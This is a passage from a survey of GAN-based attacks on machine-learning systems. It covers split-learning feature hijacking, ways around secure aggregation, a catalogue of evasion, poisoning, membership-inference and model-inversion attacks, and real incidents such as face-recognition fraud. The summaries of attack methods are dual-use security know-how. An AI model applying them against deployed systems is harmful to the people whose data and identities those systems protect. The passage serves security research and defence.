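The reconstructions closely followed the originals on handwritten digits, clothing and faces, although in principle the attack could match the features as a whole but pair them wrongly, so that one person's photograph decodes to another's face. Giving the client more layers mostly slowed the attack, and using a different public face collection made little difference. When Pasquini and colleagues removed one digit from the public data, the server could still reconstruct it, usually with slightly more error. The detail must therefore have come largely from the client's features, unlike in a latent search on a weak gradient.

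Clients can train their layers to make the features less dependent on the input, but the server can override this by scaling up its own loss. Pasquini and colleagues also thought the attack would be hard to detect, because clients never see the whole model. However, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) rates checks for abnormal gradients as effective against hijacking, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SplitOut, which stops training when the server's gradients look like outliers. Such checks would not catch the attack in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), where the server also uses adversarial training but returns the genuine gradients. That attack gets weaker as the client keeps more layers.

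### Secure aggregation

In a common design for secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the three hospitals have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, and their pairs agree on 7, 3 and 5:

| Hospital | Value it sends |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 + 7 + 3 = 10.2 |
| B | 0.4 − 7 + 5 = −1.6 |
| C | 0.5 − 3 − 5 = −7.5 |
| Sum | 1.1 |

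The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct total. An attacker trying to invert the gradients then faces one large batch instead of three small ones. The protection grows with the number of clients, so it is weak with only three hospitals. If one of them helps the server, each of the other two has its update hidden only by the other's.

A malicious server can also get around it with LOKI, an attack described by Guo and colleagues, which sends each client a differently altered model so that their contributions stay separate within the sum. The hospitals could detect this by checking whether they all received the same model. Inspecting the parameters would probably also expose the attack by Diana and colleagues, because so many neurons have identical weights.

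Secure aggregation doesn't stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which uses only the combined update that every client receives. It also can't protect split learning in its usual form, where the server has to process each client's features separately. According to Carletti and colleagues, secure aggregation also requires extra computing and communication, which may be too much for small devices.

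### Differential privacy

Differential privacy combines clipping and noise, and the noise provides most of the protection against these attacks. Clipping had no effect on the text attack, while every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tested reduced exact recovery to zero. GUIDE, which is meant to clean up reconstructions, stopped helping once noise had ruined them.

Li and colleagues still obtained recognisable images after combining clipping with noise, but their noise was weak by formal standards. The clipping limit was 40 times the standard deviation of the noise. With δ at 0.00001, that gives an ε of nearly 1,000 for a single upload, so the test provides little evidence about differential privacy at useful settings. Jeon and colleagues consider differential privacy a valid defence if clients choose the noise conservatively, but warn that heavy noise slows training and makes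 the right level hard to choose.

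## What does the catalogue show when the attacks are set side by side?

The table lists 26 GAN-based attacks from the five families. It is a selection, so counts from it describe only these rows. In the third column, access to the target model comes before the semicolon and auxiliary data after it. "Custom" marks a GAN that follows none of the standard variants, and a dash marks an unstated detail.

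| Attack | Attacker's aim | Access; auxiliary data | Capability | GAN variant | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evasion** | | | | | |
| MalGAN (2017) | Pass malware off as harmless | Black-box (labels), feature list known; malware and ordinary programs | Submits inputs, model in use | Custom, surrogate as discriminator | Centralised |
| Natural adversarial examples (2017) | Any wrong answer | Black-box (labels); unlabelled images | Submits inputs, model in use | WGAN | Centralised |
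| AdvGAN (2018) | A chosen wrong class | White-box while training the generator, or black-box; similar images | Submits inputs, model in use | Custom, generator alters an image | Centralised |
| Unrestricted examples (2018) | A chosen wrong class, with no original image | White-box; labelled images | Submits inputs, model in use | AC-GAN | Centralised |
| Adversarial glasses (2018) | Avoid recognition or impersonate someone | White-box; pictures of glasses, photographs of the wearer | Appears on camera, model in use | DCGAN | Centralised |
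| IDSGAN (2018) | Hide network attacks | Black-box (labels); traffic records | Submits inputs, model in use | WGAN, surrogate as critic | Centralised |
| CT-GAN (2019) | A wrong diagnosis | None; lung scans | Alters scans before diagnosis | CGAN | Centralised |
| DaST (2020) | Build a surrogate for gradient attacks | Black-box; none | Submits inputs, model in use | Custom, surrogate as discriminator | Centralised |
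| AMT-GAN (2022) | Be matched to someone else | None to the target, but other recognisers needed; face and makeup photographs | Alters own photographs before posting | CycleGAN's loss | Centralised |
| **Poisoning** | | | | | |
| pGAN (2019) | Raise the error rate | White-box; the training data | Active supplier of training data | CGAN plus a classifier | Centralised |
| PoisonGAN (2021) | Mislabel a class the attacker lacks, or add a backdoor | White-box; own data | Active client, during training | Custom, global model as discriminator | Decentralised |
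| VagueGAN (2024) | Lower overall accuracy | White-box, but the generator does not use it; own data | Active client, during training | Custom, weakened feedback | Decentralised |
| PoiCGAN (2026) | Make the model confuse two classes | White-box, but the generator does not use it; own data | Active client, during training | CGAN | Decentralised |
| **Membership inference** | | | | | |
| LOGAN (2017) | Find a GAN's training records | White-box or generated samples; candidate records | Passive, after training | DCGAN | Centralised |
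| GAN-Leaks (2019) | Find a GAN's training records | White-box or generated samples; similar data for a reference GAN | Passive, after training | Any, as a reference | Centralised |
| GAN-enhanced membership inference (2020) | Find a shared classifier's training records | White-box; own data | Passive client, during training | — | Decentralised |
| **Class representation inference** | | | | | |
| Client attack by Hitaj and colleagues (2017) | See typical members of a hidden class | White-box; class labels only | Active client, during training | DCGAN, shared model as discriminator | Decentralised |
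| mGAN-AI (2018) | See what one client's data look like | White-box plus each client's update; data such as a test set | Passive or active server, during training | CGAN, shared model as discriminator | Decentralised |
| Attack on tabular data (2022) | Learn how features are distributed in a class | White-box; own records | Active client, during training | Custom, shared model as discriminator | Decentralised |
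| C-GANs (2023) | See typical members of a hidden class | White-box; own data | Active client, during training | Custom, shared model as discriminator | Decentralised |
| **Preimage inference** | | | | | |
| GMI (2019) | See the person behind a class | White-box; public faces | Passive, after training | WGAN | Centralised |
| KEDMI (2020) | Get many pictures of that person | White-box; public faces | Passive, after training | Custom, discriminator learns the target's soft labels | Centralised |
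| Feature-space hijacking (2020) | Recover images from features | The client's features, but not its layers; public images | Active server, during training | Custom, client's layers as generator | Decentralised |
| Gradient inversion with a generative prior (2021) | Recover images from a gradient | White-box plus the client's gradient; a generator trained on similar images | Passive server, during training | StyleGAN | Decentralised |
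| GGL (2022) | Recover images from a degraded gradient | White-box plus the client's gradient; a generator trained on similar images | Passive server, during training | Any, trained in advance | Decentralised |
| Plug & Play (2022) | See the person behind a class | White-box; a ready-made generator | Passive, after training | StyleGAN | Centralised |

### Which attacks need white-box access?

All four class representation attacks and five of the six preimage attacks use the target model's parameters or gradients. These attackers have no example of what they want to reconstruct, so they must get most of their information from the model, and a gradient provides far more of it per step than a prediction does. The exception is feature-space hijacking, in which the server never sees the client's layers but controls the gradients that train them.

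Inversion is possible without white-box access, but it can take many queries. Cai and colleagues describe an attack based on BEGAN in which the generator learns to produce inputs that the target model assigns to a chosen class. A second classifier replaces the discriminator and learns to imitate the target. The attacker starts from random noise and needs no real data, but the attack took 1,280,000 queries, and Cai and colleagues think the target's owner could easily detect that many.

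Evasion depends much less on white-box access. Only two of the nine evasion attacks, the glasses and the unrestricted examples, need it in every version listed. An evasion attacker usually starts with a program or an image and needs to know whether a change to it worked, so a predicted label can be enough. CT-GAN and AMT-GAN need no access to the target, though AMT-GAN's success varied widely between recognisers.

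Almost every attacker needs some auxiliary data. DaST is the clearest exception, and the client attack by Hitaj and colleagues needs only the names of the classes. Cai and colleagues argue that mGAN-AI assumes the server holds a global dataset, and that such a server wouldn't need a GAN. This objection would be decisive if the server's data included the victim's records. But a test set of ordinary digits can help train the discriminator without revealing that one client's digits are rotated, which is what the attack recovered.

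### What joint training gives an attacker

Eleven of the 26 attacks take place in a decentralised setting. The attacker is a client in seven of them and the server in four.

A client in federated learning gets white-box access to the model by taking part in training. GMI and the attack by Hitaj and colleagues are both meant to show what a hidden class looks like, but they differ in how the attacker gets the model. The GMI attacker first has to obtain a copy of the finished model, perhaps by stealing it, while a client receives a new copy every round and can influence how the other clients train it.

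An attacker's position largely determines which attacks make sense. In the table, clients carry out all the decentralised poisoning and the server carries out all the decentralised preimage inference. A malicious server has little use for poisoned images because it can change the global model directly. A client seldom sees another client's gradient or features in isolation.

VagueGAN and PoiCGAN show that an attacker may not need all the access a client has. The malicious client receives the global model, but its generator learns only from the client's own data. The attacker needs to be a client mainly so that its poisoned updates are averaged into the global model.

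None of the nine evasion attacks uses a decentralised setting, but federated learning doesn't protect a model from evasion. A client that keeps the final model has everything AdvGAN needs to train its generator. A dishonest employee at one of the three hospitals could prepare altered photographs for use at the other two.

### Why some variants suit some aims

Four of the attacks use a conditional GAN. In pGAN and PoiCGAN, the attacker wants images that will enter training under a particular label, so a generator that takes the label as input suits this goal. mGAN-AI uses labels to request samples of a particular class. CT-GAN is conditioned instead on the tissue around the blanked-out cube. The unrestricted examples use an AC-GAN because its built-in classifier can check that a generated 3 still looks like a 3.

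The three attacks that use a WGAN (natural adversarial examples, IDSGAN and GMI) all require the attacker to train a GAN from scratch on whatever data are available, so stable training is valuable. A WGAN's critic does not output probabilities, but none of the three attacks needs them.

StyleGAN appears only in preimage attacks, where realism matters most and the attacker can use a generator that someone else has trained. A face generator is less useful for disguising network traffic. InfoGAN doesn't appear in the table, although its separable controls seem useful for changing one feature of an image at a time.

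These patterns partly reflect when the attacks were published. The DCGAN attacks date from 2017 and 2018, the WGAN attacks from 2017 to 2019, and the StyleGAN attacks from 2021 and 2022. Researchers tended to use a good generator that was available at the time, so the table can't show that a DCGAN was the best choice for designing glasses.

In eight attacks, the target model or an imitation of it serves as the discriminator. MalGAN, IDSGAN and DaST have to train the imitation by querying the target model. PoisonGAN and the four class representation attacks get the target model, or most of it, through joint training. In all eight, the choice of GAN variant mainly affects the generator, because the target model largely determines what the generator can learn from the discriminator.

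### How earlier surveys divide the same attacks

Three surveys from 2021 sort many of these papers differently. Cai and colleagues classify attacks on models by the information they expose. They coined the term "preimage privacy" for model inversion and the reconstruction of training data, and they file GMI under it. They treat joint training separately, listing the attack by Hitaj and colleagues as a threat to "data feature" and mGAN-AI as a threat to "user information". The table above puts both attacks under class representation inference.

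*Generative Models for Security* separates attacks that use a generative model from attacks on one. The survey also has sections on particular applications, so MalGAN appears twice, as a way to disguise malware and as a way to make adversarial examples. This arrangement brings in attacks that a list of classifiers might miss, such as generated "masterprints", which are fingerprints that match many different people, and GANs that invent domain names to get past detectors of malicious ones.

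*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) covers only attacks on generative models and sorts them by the component under attack, such as the generator, the discriminator or the training data. In this survey, evasion means choosing a latent vector that makes a generator produce the wrong thing, such as a shoe instead of a portrait. Most of the evasion attacks in the table above would fall outside its scope because they target classifiers.

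Papers therefore classify LOGAN differently. Cai and colleagues list it under membership privacy, while *Generative Models for Security* classes such attacks as exploratory attacks on generative models. Sun and colleagues describe membership inference from a discriminator's scores as an attack on the discriminator, and put GAN-Leaks, the distance-based method of Chen and colleagues, under attacks on the generator. That division fits LOGAN's white-box version but not its black-box version, which uses the generator's samples.

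The co-membership attack, which tests whether a group of records was in a GAN's training set, is a second attack described at two access levels. The attacker trains a network to find latent vectors from which the generator can reproduce the records, and takes a small average error as a sign of membership. Cai and colleagues call this a white-box attack and say it is impossible in a black-box setting. But Sun and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker can choose latent vectors but can't see the generator's gradient, and so estimates it from small changes. A hospital that relied on the first description might publish an interface to its generator, believing the attack couldn't work through it.

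*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a newer catalogue that focuses on defence. It reviews 185 studies and sorts them by defensive function, GAN architecture, field of use and threat model.

### How realistic are the threat models?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could see and change in their systems. They conclude that every type of attack they considered is possible against some systems, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice.

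White-box evasion requires both the model and the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents reported a system that gave third parties both. More respondents reported the conditions for black-box evasion (34.6%) and membership inference (37.3%). GMI, KEDMI and Plug & Play, listed in the table above, all need a copy of a centrally trained model. Third parties could get the model itself in 7.7% of cases, although an employee or a thief might also have a copy.

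The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could send:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | About 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000, but limited | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | About 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Eight of the 11 papers on black-box evasion that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison tested attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few real systems had a query limit in that range. Several GAN-based attacks need far more, from about 800,000 queries per image for the simple search for natural adversarial examples to 20 million for DaST. Only the systems with no query limit, about one in six, would be certain to allow these attacks.

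Poisoning research also assumes that the attacker has extensive access to the training data. In a typical paper, the attacker alters 10–30% of the data, and pGAN's main experiment went up to 40%. Only 6.6% of respondents said that third parties could access their training data. However, some who kept their data closed had collected much of it from public sources, where an attacker could have added poisoned samples beforehand. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else, which gives an attacker another route.

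The survey measures access by outsiders, so it gives little guidance on federated learning, where the attacker is a participant. Each respondent described one project and may not have known every way to access it.

Network intrusion detectors are harder to attack than the average target in this survey. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real attackers lack white-box access to these detectors, that the detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query, and that the features they use constrain one another. IDSGAN needs the detector's classification of each altered record, so the lack of query access alone would seriously hinder it. The 2026 paper argues that the most practical attack is to make blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

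### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also examined a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most of these samples were unlike anything in the detector's training set. In a small group of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been around for decades.

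This sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would not include a page crafted well enough to look clearly harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title, though their abstract refers to "abundant real-world evidence" that attackers use simple tactics.

They also give reasons why simple tactics might be enough. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems can also have several layers. Facebook's spam detection, for example, uses early layers to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries, and delays its verdict. An attacker who trains a generator against one model would still have to pass the other layers and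 would get slow, confusing feedback.

Research papers on attacks and defences of this kind seldom consider the money or human effort involved. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 such papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort.

Later papers on intrusion detection repeat the finding that real attackers don't use gradients. But both *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and the *No-Defense* paper cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so they add little independent evidence.

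### Case studies and incidents

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that includes case studies of their use. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 42 "real-world" case studies as of November 2025, but some of these are tests. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reproduces the record of one, labelled an exercise, in which MITRE's own team fooled a commercial face-identification service. Mitchell's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes another, in which the biometrics company iProov used face-swap tools and virtual camera software to get past remote identity checks in a test environment.

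*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks drawn mainly from ATLAS and noted that academics carried out some of them with no malicious purpose, and that it is unclear who would want to use them in real life.

Since October 2025, ATLAS has graded each technique by the evidence for it (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE (2026) has since added a filter so that defenders can sort techniques by grade. The grades apply to techniques, not tools, so a "realized" grade for evasion would not mean anyone had used a GAN.

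The closest real case is a tax fraud in China. According to AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), two people got past the face recognition on a local government's tax system, set up a shell company and sent invoices to supposed clients. They began in 2018 and collected $77 million. PromptRiskDB, which republishes the ATLAS record, reports that they used a virtual camera app to show the system a generated video. Neither account names the model that generated the video, and it may not have been a GAN, since *Generative Models for Security* notes that one early method of making deepfakes used autoencoders.

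The same survey mentions several cases in which fraudsters used imitated voices to persuade companies to send money. These frauds deceived people rather than models, and the tools for imitating voices include autoencoders as well as GANs.

Other attackers have fooled face recognition with much simpler tools. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) reports that local government employees in Wenzhou wore printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. The employees needed a photograph and a printer, while the glasses designed with a GAN required white-box access to the recogniser.

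None of these sources documents a malicious attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker is known to have used a GAN, but such an attack could easily go unrecorded. Eight of the attacks in the table are purely passive, and someone who runs GMI on a stolen copy of the hospitals' model leaves no trace in the hospitals' logs. Evasion leaves an altered input behind, but an investigator who finds a strange photograph may be unable to tell whether it was made with a GAN, a gradient method or an image editor.
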